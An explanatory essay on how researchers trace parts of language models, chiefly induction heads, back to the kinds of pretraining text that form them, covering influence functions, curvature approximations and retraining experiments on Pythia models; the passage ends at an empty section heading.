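# Which Kinds of Pretraining Text Build Which Parts of a Language Model

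## The question and the concepts it rests on

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. During pretraining, its developers run it on a very large collection of writing and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to improve its predictions. The collection includes web pages, computer code, scientific papers, court opinions, novels and chat logs. Some parts of the network develop recognisable functions, such as continuing a phrase that occurred earlier in the document, matching brackets or supplying facts about Paris. Researchers have begun to ask whether they can trace such parts back to the kinds of writing that produced them.

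Answering the question is like filling in a table. Each row is a genre, meaning a kind of text in the training corpus, and each column is a component, meaning a part of the network and its weights. Each cell holds a number for how much that genre contributed to that component. A developer could use the table to look up what a model would lose without court opinions, or which text to leave out so that an unwanted component never forms. Filling it in first requires deciding what counts as a component, what counts as a genre, and, hardest of all, what "contributed" means.

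### How text changes weights

A model processes text as tokens, short strings that are often whole words and sometimes fragments. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that did come next, so the loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The gradient is, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A training step computes the gradient on a batch of text and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

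The Pythia family of openly published models gives a sense of the scale of pretraining (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). Each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or roughly two million tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps.

The gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients of its sequences, so at any single step a researcher could split the gradient for one component's weights into a part from code, a part from court opinions and so on. Adding up those parts over the whole run would not fill in the table, because the gradient from a page of code at step 5,000 depends on the weights at that step, which every other genre helped to shape.

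### Heads, MLP layers, features and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the architecture in terms of a residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The final vector is a plain sum:

final vector = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

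A linear map then turns this vector into logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Because the vector is a sum and the map is linear, each component adds its own contribution to every logit (up to a rescaling step), so "the contribution of one head" has a definite meaning.

An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a query vector computed at the current position with key vectors computed at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the higher the attention weight on its position, and the weights from the current position sum to one. The head then transforms the content at those positions, sums it in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The matrices that determine where the head reads are therefore separate from those that determine what it writes.

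A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. Each of its many neurons responds to a pattern in the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector in proportion to the response. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them inconvenient as columns for the table, so researchers often work with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rebuilds the model's activations from a long list of directions. Its training objective penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many directions at once, so only a few are active on any given token. A direction that tends to be active for one recognisable concept is called a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists instability across random seeds among the method's known failures, so a column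 headed by an SAE feature depends partly on which autoencoder produced it.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation. Earlier work found that different model families form different specific circuits for the same task, and *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) confirms this for models of about a billion parameters. Barez and colleagues note that even within one training run, the heads that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists. A column labelled "layer 5, head 7" therefore makes sense for only one model, while a class such as "induction heads" applies more readily across models.

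### The induction circuit

Most experiments on the origins of components use induction heads as their test case, because researchers understand how these heads work and can score them with a simple test. The standard account is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022).

In their example, "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the likely next word is "sat". For simplicity, we can treat each word as one token. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information from there. At "sat", it adds information about "cat", so the vector there encodes both "sat" and the fact that "cat" came before it. In a later layer, an induction head forms a query from the final "cat". This query matches the key at "sat" because that key encodes the preceding "cat". The head therefore attends mostly to "sat" and copies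 it forward, raising its logit. Because the induction head depends on the previous-token head's output, the two heads must be in different layers, and ordinary one-layer models do not form the circuit.

This procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so the standard test feeds the model a block of random tokens followed by the same block again. Olsson and colleagues call a head an induction head if it does two things on such input: it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises that token's logit (copying). If the block is n tokens long, the token at position t in the second copy first occurred at position t − n, so the head should attend to position t − n + 1. The prefix-matching score is the average attention weight on that target and ranges from zero to one.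 Because it doesn't measure copying, a high score is strong but incomplete evidence that a head is an induction head.

In-context learning occurs when a model uses information from earlier in a text to predict later tokens better, without any change to its weights. The in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model with a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th scores −0.4, and a lower score means stronger in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues concede that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, though they found that other choices led to the same conclusions. The score describes the whole model, so a change in it does not by itself show that any particular head is responsible.

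In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and in-context learning improved sharply over the same period. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could do both the previous-token step and the induction step, one-layer models also acquired in-context learning. They rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, and as correlational for large models. This matters for the table because a genre that speeds up the formation of induction heads may not improve in-context learning by the same amount in a large model.

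### Two ways to divide a corpus

The simplest way to define a genre is by where the text came from. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) is an English corpus built from 22 named sources, and much of the research on components uses models trained on it.

| Source in the Pile | Contents | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | General web pages | 18.1% |
| PubMed Central | Full biomedical articles | 14.4% |
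| Books3 | Fiction and nonfiction books | 12.1% |
| OpenWebText2 | Web pages that Reddit users upvoted | 10.0% |
| ArXiv | Research papers in LaTeX | 9.0% |
| GitHub | Source code | 7.6% |
| FreeLaw | US court opinions | 6.1% |
| Stack Exchange | Questions and answers | 5.1% |
| 14 smaller sources | Patents, subtitles, chat logs, email and others | 17.6% |

Source labels are easy to assign and leave little room for dispute, but each one bundles several properties. The arXiv papers combine mathematics and physics with LaTeX, a markup language full of paired braces and repeated commands. If training on arXiv helps form an attention head, either the subject matter or the markup may be responsible. The Books3 label covers both novels and nonfiction.

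Source labels are also of little use for describing newer corpora, because most of the text can fall under a single label. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that web pages from the Common Crawl archive make up 76% of the pretraining mix for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.04%.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to sort web pages into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats such as tutorial, academic writing or question-and-answer forum. Topic and format are nearly independent, with an overlap of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete redundancy). Automatic clustering of the same pages mostly recovered topics and largely missed formats, so a researcher who wants to sort pages by format needs a classifier built for that purpose. The Olmo 3 team used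 only the topic labels.

Much of what the format labels capture has an older name in linguistics, register, which means a variety of text defined by the situation of its use, such as news, reviews or song lyrics. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) labels web text with nine main registers, including how-to instructions, narrative, opinion and interactive discussion. A page can receive several labels or none, and one of the nine, machine translation, describes how a text was produced more than its purpose. About 695 billion tokens of informational description are available, compared with 20 billion of lyrics. Researchers in language technology usually say "genre" instead of "register"; here the word also covers divisions by source.

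### Models with a public record

Researchers outside a company need access to a model's training text to trace a component of the model back to it. Many developers who publish a model's weights keep the data private, so this research relies on a few fully open model families, whose training data is also public.

Biderman and colleagues designed Pythia for such work. Its models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed, and within each version all sizes were given the same data in the same order. Each model comes with 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and with tools that reconstruct the contents of every batch. A researcher can load a checkpoint from just before a head forms, change the text that comes next, and compare the result with the original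 run. In a similar experiment, Biderman and colleagues retrained models over the last 7% and 21% of the run with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, and bias fell on a targeted benchmark. They measured the models' behaviour but did not examine their components.

The OLMo family offers the same openness at larger sizes. Olmo 3 comes in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and its developers released the data and intermediate checkpoints. They estimate that the 32-billion-parameter model cost about $2.75 million, including later training, which makes it too expensive to retrain once for every row of the table. Researchers in this field often compromise by retraining only small models. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, for example, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters on altered data, but for OLMo-2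 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters they only inspected the text that their method selected.

### What "build" can mean

Suppose someone announces that code builds induction heads. The sentence could make any of four claims, and they need different experiments.

The claim that code builds induction heads may mean only that the two go together. The heads might be most active on code, for example, or form while the model is seeing a lot of it. A researcher can establish this by measurement alone, either by running the model over each genre and recording the heads' activity or by matching checkpoints to the batches that preceded them. Such a correlation is weak evidence that code built the heads. Induction heads are also highly active on repeated random tokens, though no one thinks that training on random tokens built them.

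A stronger claim is that extra code makes the heads form sooner. Researchers can test this by inserting additional code at chosen steps, inserting the same amount of randomly chosen text in a control run, and comparing the prefix-matching scores as training proceeds. Chen and colleagues did this with individual training samples that their method had ranked as influential, duplicating at most 10% of the data, and the heads formed earlier than in the controls. They describe the samples as sufficient to drive the mechanism. Strict sufficiency would require the heads to form in a model trained only on those samples, which only such a training run could test.

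The claim may also be that code is necessary, meaning that the heads do not form at all without it. To show this, a researcher has to remove the text for the whole run and train long enough to tell absence from delay. When Chen and colleagues blocked the influential samples from affecting the weights during the period of head formation, the heads formed late or grew slowly, and they called the samples necessary. But the scores in the altered runs eventually reached levels comparable to one another, so the deletion shows an effect on timing and does not establish necessity.

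Chen and colleagues conclude that the eventual formation of the heads is a "collective property" of the training distribution. This points to the remaining meaning of "build", in which code is rich in a pattern that other text also contains. Code repeats variable names, court opinions repeat the names of the parties, and forum threads quote earlier posts. If repetition is what matters, a model trained without code can learn induction from the other genres. Deleting any one genre might then change almost nothing, while deleting all of them would prevent the heads from forming. To detect this, researchers need to remove genres jointly as well as singly. They can also replace a genre with artificial text that shares the suspected pattern and little else. If the heads still form on schedule, the pattern is enough to produce them. Chan and co-workers took this approach with synthetic sequences,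 in experiments summarised by Barez and colleagues, and found that in-context learning emerged only when items came in bursts and many classes were rare. These are statistical properties of the data, so in principle any genre that has them could meet the requirement.

Because of this redundancy, the entries in a column of the table need not add up to 100%. Deleting one kind of text at a time can produce a column of near-zeros even when the component depends entirely on its training text. A number in the table is hard to interpret without knowing which of the four claims it measures.

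The claim that a genre of text builds a component is easy to confuse with the claim that the component produces a behaviour, but each needs separate evidence. To test whether a head is necessary for a behaviour, researchers disable the head in the finished model and see whether the behaviour disappears. That experiment doesn't show which text produced the head.

### Four kinds of evidence

Two of the available methods estimate effects without a new training run. Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less, and susceptibilities estimate how a component responds to a slight shift in the mixture of text. Both can fill in many cells with little compute, but they estimate the effects of small changes around existing weights. Removing a genre entirely is a large change, and the rest of the corpus may compensate for the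 missing text, so these methods cannot establish on their own that a genre is necessary for a component.

Training runs on altered data can show that text causes a component to form earlier or later, provided there is a matched control. Each comparison requires at least one run, so researchers use small models and test few combinations of text and component. Ablations of whole genres come closest to testing whether a model needs a kind of text, and researchers have run them at a larger scale. Myntti and colleagues, for example, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens each. But these experiments usually score the finished models on benchmarks, so they measure abilities such as commonsense reasoning and don't examine the heads and circuits behind them.

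## Influence functions aimed at a single component

The surest way to learn what one document contributed to a model is to retrain the model without it, but doing that for millions of documents would take too much compute. Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation on the model's existing weights. They come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Researchers usually calculate a document's influence on a model's predictions, but Chen and colleagues calculate its influence on a single attention head. Their results fill in one column of the table by document rather than by genre.

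### From one extra example to a change in the model

Let θ be the full list of weights and R(θ) the average loss over the N training examples. Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimize R. The loss is flat at a minimum, so the gradient ∇R(θ*) is zero.

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Setting ε to 1/N has the same effect as adding a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/N removes z. The minimum moves to new weights θ_ε, and there the gradient of the new objective is zero:

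∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

To find the shift without retraining, we need to know how ∇R behaves near the old minimum. It starts from zero at θ* and grows roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The Hessian H, which is the matrix of second derivatives of R, sets the rate. So ∇R(θ_ε) is approximately H(θ_ε − θ*). Putting this into the equation and dropping terms smaller than ε gives

θ_ε − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

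With a single weight, this is the slope divided by the curvature. If z has a slope of −2, the weight moves up by 0.5 for each unit of ε when the curvature is 4, and by 2 when the curvature is 1. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training examples. High curvature means moving the weight would raise the loss on a lot of other text, so one example can't shift it far.

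The last step turns a shift in the weights into a change in something we care about. Let f(θ) be any differentiable quantity, such as the loss on a test sentence. By the chain rule, f changes by ε times

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A positive influence means that extra weight on z would raise f. The product of ∇f and H⁻¹ takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't involve z, so a researcher computes it once. Each training example then requires one gradient and one dot product.

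Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) that the summed scores of many documents do not equal the effect of changing those documents together. Experiments on components alter many thousands of samples at once, so researchers can use the scores to help choose which samples to alter, but they have to retrain the model to measure the effect.

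### Curvature for a real network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a language model, because many settings of the weights give the same loss and developers stop training while the loss is still falling. Away from a minimum, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss curves downwards in some directions, and dividing by a negative curvature reverses the sign of the estimated shift. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues therefore use the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related measure of curvature whose eigenvalues are never negative. They also add a small positive number λ, the damping, to every eigenvalue so that the calculation never divides by zero.

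With these repairs, the formula approximates a restricted kind of further training rather than full retraining. This training lowers the loss on the added example while penalising changes in the network's outputs on the training data and large changes in its weights. Because the approximation covers only weights close to the current ones, Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to miss events such as "the formation of complex circuits". The induction circuit is an obvious example, so theory gives little assurance that influence functions can find the text that produces an induction head.

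The other obstacle is the size of the curvature matrix, which has a row and a column for each weight. The query and key weights of a single head in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model form a 128 by 512 matrix. That is 65,536 weights, so their curvature matrix has about 4.3 billion entries. The curvature matrix for the whole model would have around 5 × 10¹⁵.

The usual remedy begins with K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015). At any one token, the gradient for a weight is the input that the weight multiplies times the gradient at the output it feeds. The curvature for a pair of weights is therefore an average, across tokens, of the product of two inputs and two output gradients. K-FAC treats the inputs and the output gradients as independent, so it can average the input products and the gradient products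 separately. In the example, this leaves a 512-by-512 matrix for the inputs and a 128-by-128 matrix for the outputs, or about 279,000 entries. Inverting these two matrices is enough to invert the large one.

K-FAC gives a set of directions in weight space and a curvature along each. The directions are usually reasonable, but the independence assumption distorts the curvatures. In *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018), George, Laurent and colleagues keep the directions but measure the average squared gradient along each one directly. This method is called eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC. They prove that its total squared error, over all entries of the curvature matrix, is never larger than K-FAC's. They also warn that a better approximation of the matrix does not guarantee a more accurate result after inverting it and multiplying by a gradient.

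In practice, a researcher rewrites a gradient in terms of the K-FAC directions, divides each coordinate by the measured curvature plus λ, and converts the result back. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influences in models of up to 52 billion parameters. They treated the layers as independent, so a document's total influence is a sum with one term for each layer. They included only the MLP weights and held the attention heads fixed.

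### Replacing the test loss with a probe

Mechanistic Data Attribution, by Chen and colleagues, extends the splitting of influence from layers to individual components by changing the formula in two ways.

The first concerns f. The researchers replace the loss on some test text with a probe, a differentiable score of how well one component does its job. For an induction head, they run the model on repeated blocks of random tokens, as in the prefix-matching test, and measure how much the head's own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, averaged over positions and sequences. For a previous-token head, the probe is the head's average attention weight on the preceding position in random text.

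The second change restricts the calculation to the component's own weights. If c marks those weights, the influence of a training sample z is

−∇_c f_probeᵀ H_c⁻¹ ∇_c L(z)

L(z) is still the loss of the whole model on z, but the gradient is taken only with respect to the head's weights. An induction head has query, key, value and output matrices. Chen and colleagues treat the query and key matrices as one block, because attention depends on the product of a query and a key, so the effect of changing one matrix depends on the other. They treat the value and output matrices as separate blocks and add up the influences of the three blocks. For a previous-token head, whose only function is to attend to the right place, they use just the query and key matrices.

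A component with two weights illustrates the formula. Its curvature matrix is diag(4, 1), so the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, and the weights do not interact. The probe gradient is (1, 1), so raising either weight improves the head. Training sample A has the gradient (−2, 0) and sample B has (0, −1). Training moves the weights against the gradient, so training on A raises the first weight and training on B raises the second.

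| Sample | Overlap of raw gradients | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 / 4 = 0.5 |
| B | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 / 1 = 1 |

Judged by raw gradients, A matters twice as much as B. Accounting for curvature reverses the ranking, because the rest of the corpus constrains the first weight more than the second. With damping λ, the influences become 2/(4 + λ) for A and 1/(1 + λ) for B. These are equal at λ = 2, and A ranks first above that value, so the ranking depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

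### Deleting and duplicating the top-ranked samples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) summarises recent studies as finding that influence estimates in language models can only weakly match the effects of real interventions. Chen and colleagues therefore tested their scores by retraining models. They trained the four smallest Pythia models from scratch with the original settings, saving checkpoints much more often than in the public release. In each model, they picked the strongest induction head and the window of training in which it forms, when its prefix-matching score rises from a noise level of about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. They then scored every sequence in that window.

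| Pythia model | Training steps in the window | Sequences scored | Sequences duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) |
| 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 (9.8%) |
| 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) |
| 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 (12.2%) |

The paper's limit is 10% of the window, and duplication in the largest model slightly exceeds it. A full Pythia run contains about 146 million sequences, so 100,000 sequences are less than 0.1% of the run.

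To delete the top-ranked sequences, the researchers masked their gradients. To duplicate sequences, they inserted all the copies at one point in training, which was step 900 for the smallest model. For that model, 100,000 sequences make up about 98 batches.

Previous-token heads responded the same way as induction heads when the researchers used samples ranked for previous-token heads. Deleting or inserting the same number of randomly chosen sequences had almost no effect. In the 70M and 160M models, the induction score dropped after the insertion before it rose. Chen and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that induction heads were forming faster. A large burst of unusual text may also disturb training for a while. One of their comparisons supports this, since natural samples worked better in the 14M model when spread over 500 steps than when inserted all at once.

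A random control rules out the possibility that any extra text would do, but not the possibility that the ranking merely picks out text with many repeated phrases. The researchers therefore built a stricter control, matched to the top-ranked samples on repeated pairs and triples of tokens, on entropy (how unpredictable the text is) and on domain. The top-ranked samples still had the larger effect. A genre label in the table therefore leaves out part of what matters, because sets of text from the same domains with the same short repetitions can differ in how much they speed up the head.

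When the researchers replaced the probe with one that measured only where the head attends, the ranking was less effective, so measuring copying as well helps to identify useful text. They also switched off the target head in the 14M model at successive checkpoints and recorded how far the logit of the correct token fell on a copying task. This drop grew over the checkpoints and responded to the interventions as the prefix-matching score did, so the heads were contributing to the right predictions as well as attending to the right positions.

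A remaining weakness of the design is that the probe and the test that produces the prefix-matching score both use repeated random tokens. A ranking built from this probe will tend to favour text that resembles the probe. The retraining shows that such text speeds up the head's response to repeated random tokens, but it is weaker evidence of how the head develops its role in ordinary prose.

### What the influential samples contain

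The influence is concentrated, though not in a handful of documents. In the 14M model, the top 10% of samples with positive scores account for about half of the total positive influence. Some samples have negative scores, meaning the formula predicts they would hinder the head, but the positive scores outweigh them.

Chen and colleagues read through the top-ranked samples and found a striking amount of mechanical repetition:

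- an XML settings file that defines one terminal colour after another, each with a long encoded string that is nearly identical to the last
- PHP code that reuses the same variable names
- a discussion of topology that repeats the same LaTeX commands
- database rows listing degree courses at a Romanian university, with the same long web query in each row
- a meaningless string in which the letters "Aczg" recur hundreds of times

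Each sample repeats a sequence of tokens after an interval, and an induction head is useful only when text repeats this way. The samples share no subject matter, and source labels would not group them either. The topology text is a question followed by an answer, so it probably comes from Stack Exchange and not from ArXiv, the more obvious place to look for LaTeX. The researchers inspected examples but did not total the influence by source, so "XML and LaTeX" describes what stood out near the top of the ranking and provides no numbers for the table.

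The samples are specific to a kind of head. In the 14M model, three induction heads shared many of their top-ranked samples with one another and far fewer with three other heads. When the researchers scored the 100,000 top samples for one induction head against every head in the model, most heads that were not induction heads received scores about ten times lower. Adding or deleting samples ranked for one induction head also changed the others. This supports using "induction heads" as a single column, since the same text appears to drive all of them.

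Influential samples were spread evenly throughout the window, although the heads form abruptly. An even spread is expected from a shuffled corpus, so it is weak evidence on its own. A more informative experiment replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later steps. These all worked better than random text. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads form through steady accumulation. Useful repetition arrives at a constant rate, the head appears once the model has processed enough of it, and the top-ranked samples make the head appear sooner because they contain more repetition per token.

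### Synthetic text with the same patterns

If repetition is what matters, synthetic repetitive text should work as well as natural text. To test this, Chen and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe the structure of the 2,000 top-ranked samples from the 14M model while ignoring their meaning. This produced about 900 distinct templates. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote Python programs to fill the templates with new content, and the researchers inserted the output into training.

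| Pythia model | Synthetic sequences inserted | Baseline induction score | Score with synthetic text | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

The scores come from the end of the training interval, when the heads are still forming or have only just formed. A gain of 10 to 16% at that point means that the head is further along, but the finished model may not have a stronger one. Over the period tracked, the added text did no visible harm to general language modelling or factual recall.

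Templates from the 14M model helped the 160M model more than its own templates did, which raised its score by only 2.6%. The researchers take this as evidence that the same structures drive the heads at every size, so a developer could use a small model to find useful text. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one model family and about a tenfold range of sizes, and it doesn't explain why the larger model's own samples made poorer templates.

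In the 14M model, synthetic text worked better than natural high-influence text at up to 50,000 samples, but natural text worked better at 100,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that the finite set of templates behind the synthetic text runs out of variety. Repetition is therefore an important part of what the natural samples provide, but variety in what repeats also seems to matter once there is enough repetition.

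### The accompanying change in in-context learning

The same interventions also changed in-context learning, which Chen and colleagues measured on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They used Olsson and colleagues' score, but subtracted the average loss over the first 50 tokens instead of the loss at the 50th. Deleting the samples that favour induction heads weakened in-context learning, and adding more of them strengthened it. The induction-head and in-context learning measures changed at about the same time.

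The WikiText-2 result matters because the text is ordinary prose and does not resemble the probe. The researchers present it as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. Adding the text did improve both induction heads and in-context learning, but this is weaker evidence that the heads caused the improvement in in-context learning. Repetitive text could also have trained other components that use context, and those could account for some or all of that improvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible. Separating the two explanations would require adding the text while preventing induction heads from forming, then checking whether in-context learning still improved.

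### Where the method stops

Restricting the formula to one component leaves out indirect influence. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so a document that strengthens the earlier head also helps the induction head, but the restricted formula does not count this effect. Suppose the second weight in the two-weight example belonged to the previous-token head. A calculation restricted to the first weight would leave sample A's influence at 0.5 and cut sample B's from 1 to 0, although B was the more influential sample. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole chain of components but decided against it, because the total would mix text that acts on the earlier head directly with text that acts on it through the induction head.

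Heads can also exchange roles. In the 14M model, the interventions changed the induction scores of all the heads in mostly the same direction, by at most about 0.1. In the 160M model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose, as though those heads had taken over its function. Anyone who tracked only that head would conclude that the intervention had damaged the mechanism. If such exchanges become more common as models grow, influence on a single head will become a less reliable measure of influence on the whole circuit.

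Chen and colleagues did not retrain the two OLMo-2 models, so there is little direct evidence about large models so far. Calculating the influences alone took 80 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 384 for the larger. The top-ranked samples include alphabetical word lists, tables of months and figures, product names that differ by one letter, and fragments of web page styling. The researchers suggest that larger models respond to more abstract kinds of repetition, but the OLMo-2 models also trained on a different corpus from Pythia's, which could explain the difference. Their examples for sparse autoencoder features, from the 70M model, are equally preliminary. The top samples for one feature contain LaTeX, and those for another contain many line breaks.

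Influence scores may also depend on when in training they are calculated. Lee, Smith and colleagues argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) that a sample's influence can change sign as a model passes from one phase of learning to the next, and that it may peak during the transition. If so, a score from one checkpoint would be a poor guide to the whole run. The swap experiment eases this concern for induction heads, but only over a window of about a thousand steps.

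Finally, the method needs a probe, which can only be designed for a component whose function is already known. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr make this objection in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026). Induction heads are unusually suitable because researchers understood them well before anyone tried to trace them to their training data. Nobody has a comparable description of the circuit behind sycophancy or harmful compliance, so there is no probe to differentiate.

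### Which meanings of "build" hold up

The experiments make a good case that certain text makes induction heads form sooner. The effect appears in four models and for two types of head, runs in both directions, and persists in a comparison with closely matched text. However, a formula selected the samples that sped up the heads, and none of the runs added or removed a whole genre. The claim that XML or code speeds up the heads is therefore untested, though it is plausible because such text is common near the top of the ranking.

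The experiments do not support the claim that the influential samples are necessary. Final scores were similar, as noted above, and the heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the window. For the 14M model, the window opens at step 1,000, after about two billion tokens of training on unaltered text, so deleting samples within the window could not test whether that earlier text was needed. Repetition in general might still be necessary. Whole documents may be too coarse a unit to test this, since researchers who reweighted individual tokens came close to preventing induction heads altogether.

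The results best fit the idea that induction heads form from a pattern many genres share. Samples with nothing in common except repetition rank highly, artificial repetition speeds up the heads' formation, and the heads still form when most of the corpus is missing for a while. A developer who wanted to keep such a component out of a model would therefore only delay it by deleting the most influential documents. The XML entry in the induction-head column is best read as the number of training steps by which XML speeds up the heads' formation.

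## Do influence functions find the right text?

Chen and colleagues showed that the text their scores rank highest makes induction heads form sooner. Filling in the table also requires knowing whether such scores rank the text a component came from above other text. A fair check requires a case where the researcher already knows the right answer. Researchers have run such checks on a model's outputs, such as its preference for a grammatical sentence, with mixed results, which theory gave some reason to expect.

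### The question the formula answers

Damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix make the influence formula usable on a network that has not reached a unique minimum, but they also change what it estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between an influence estimate and real retraining into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Retraining from scratch begins at random weights, while the formula describes the neighbourhood of the trained ones. A network has many good solutions, so the two can end up far apart.
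- **Damping.** The added constant holds the weights close to where they were.
- **Unfinished training.** If training stopped early, running it for longer changes the model even when the data stay the same.
- **Linearisation.** The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves.
- **Solver error.** Researchers can only approximate the product of the inverse curvature matrix and a gradient.

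In the neural networks that Bae and colleagues tested, most of the gap between influence estimates and actual retraining came from the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training. They do not count these as errors, because they think the formula is a good estimate of something else, the result of restricted further training from the existing weights. They call this the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

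The difference is large in practice. Bae and colleagues removed single images from the training sets of handwritten-digit classifiers and compared the actual change in test loss with the influence estimate. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer MLP | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
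| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The individual figures are rough because there were only 20 deletions per network, but the first and last columns clearly differ. The researchers also trained a two-layer transformer on news text, for which unfinished training was the largest part of the gap. That is a concern for large language models, whose training also stops early.

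The PBRF is good enough for some tasks, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is poorly suited to finding which text built a component, because that question is about a model that was never trained on the text. The PBRF describes a model that has already been trained, then changed to remove the effect of one document while otherwise staying the same.

The formula also does not account for the history of training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that two copies of a document get the same score even if one came early in training and the other late. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) adds that the formula leaves out the effects of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

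### Random seeds and groups of documents

Retraining is an unreliable test of influence scores for single documents. Two runs on identical data produce different models if the initial weights or batch order differ. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats training as a draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing one document from a large dataset shifts that distribution very slightly, so comparing one run with the document to one run without it mostly measures chance. On this view, a low correlation between the scores and retraining results may be due to chance variation between runs rather than errors in the scores.

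Mlodozeniec and colleagues also defend the formula itself. Unrolled differentiation, an alternative method, tracks one example's effect through every step of training. They prove that it converges to the influence formula, apart from a component along flat directions of the loss, if training runs long enough with shrinking steps. The proof doesn't require the loss to have a unique minimum. In a small regression task, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. The defence is weaker for a language model that makes a single pass over its data and stops early.

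One way to reduce the noise is to average over several trained models. TRAK, which Barez and colleagues describe, does this with a handful of models, but few groups can afford to train even that many large ones.

Influence functions can also miss groups of documents that matter. Documents that overlap can each have an effect close to zero but a substantial effect together, so a ranking by single effects puts all of them near the bottom. The linear approximation also gets worse as the group grows. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the training data, the linearisation error rose sharply. Researchers are working on better estimates for groups, but *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates its estimates against the PBRF and not against the response of the original training objective, so success on that test would not establish that the estimates predict the effect of retraining.

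### Early studies of large models

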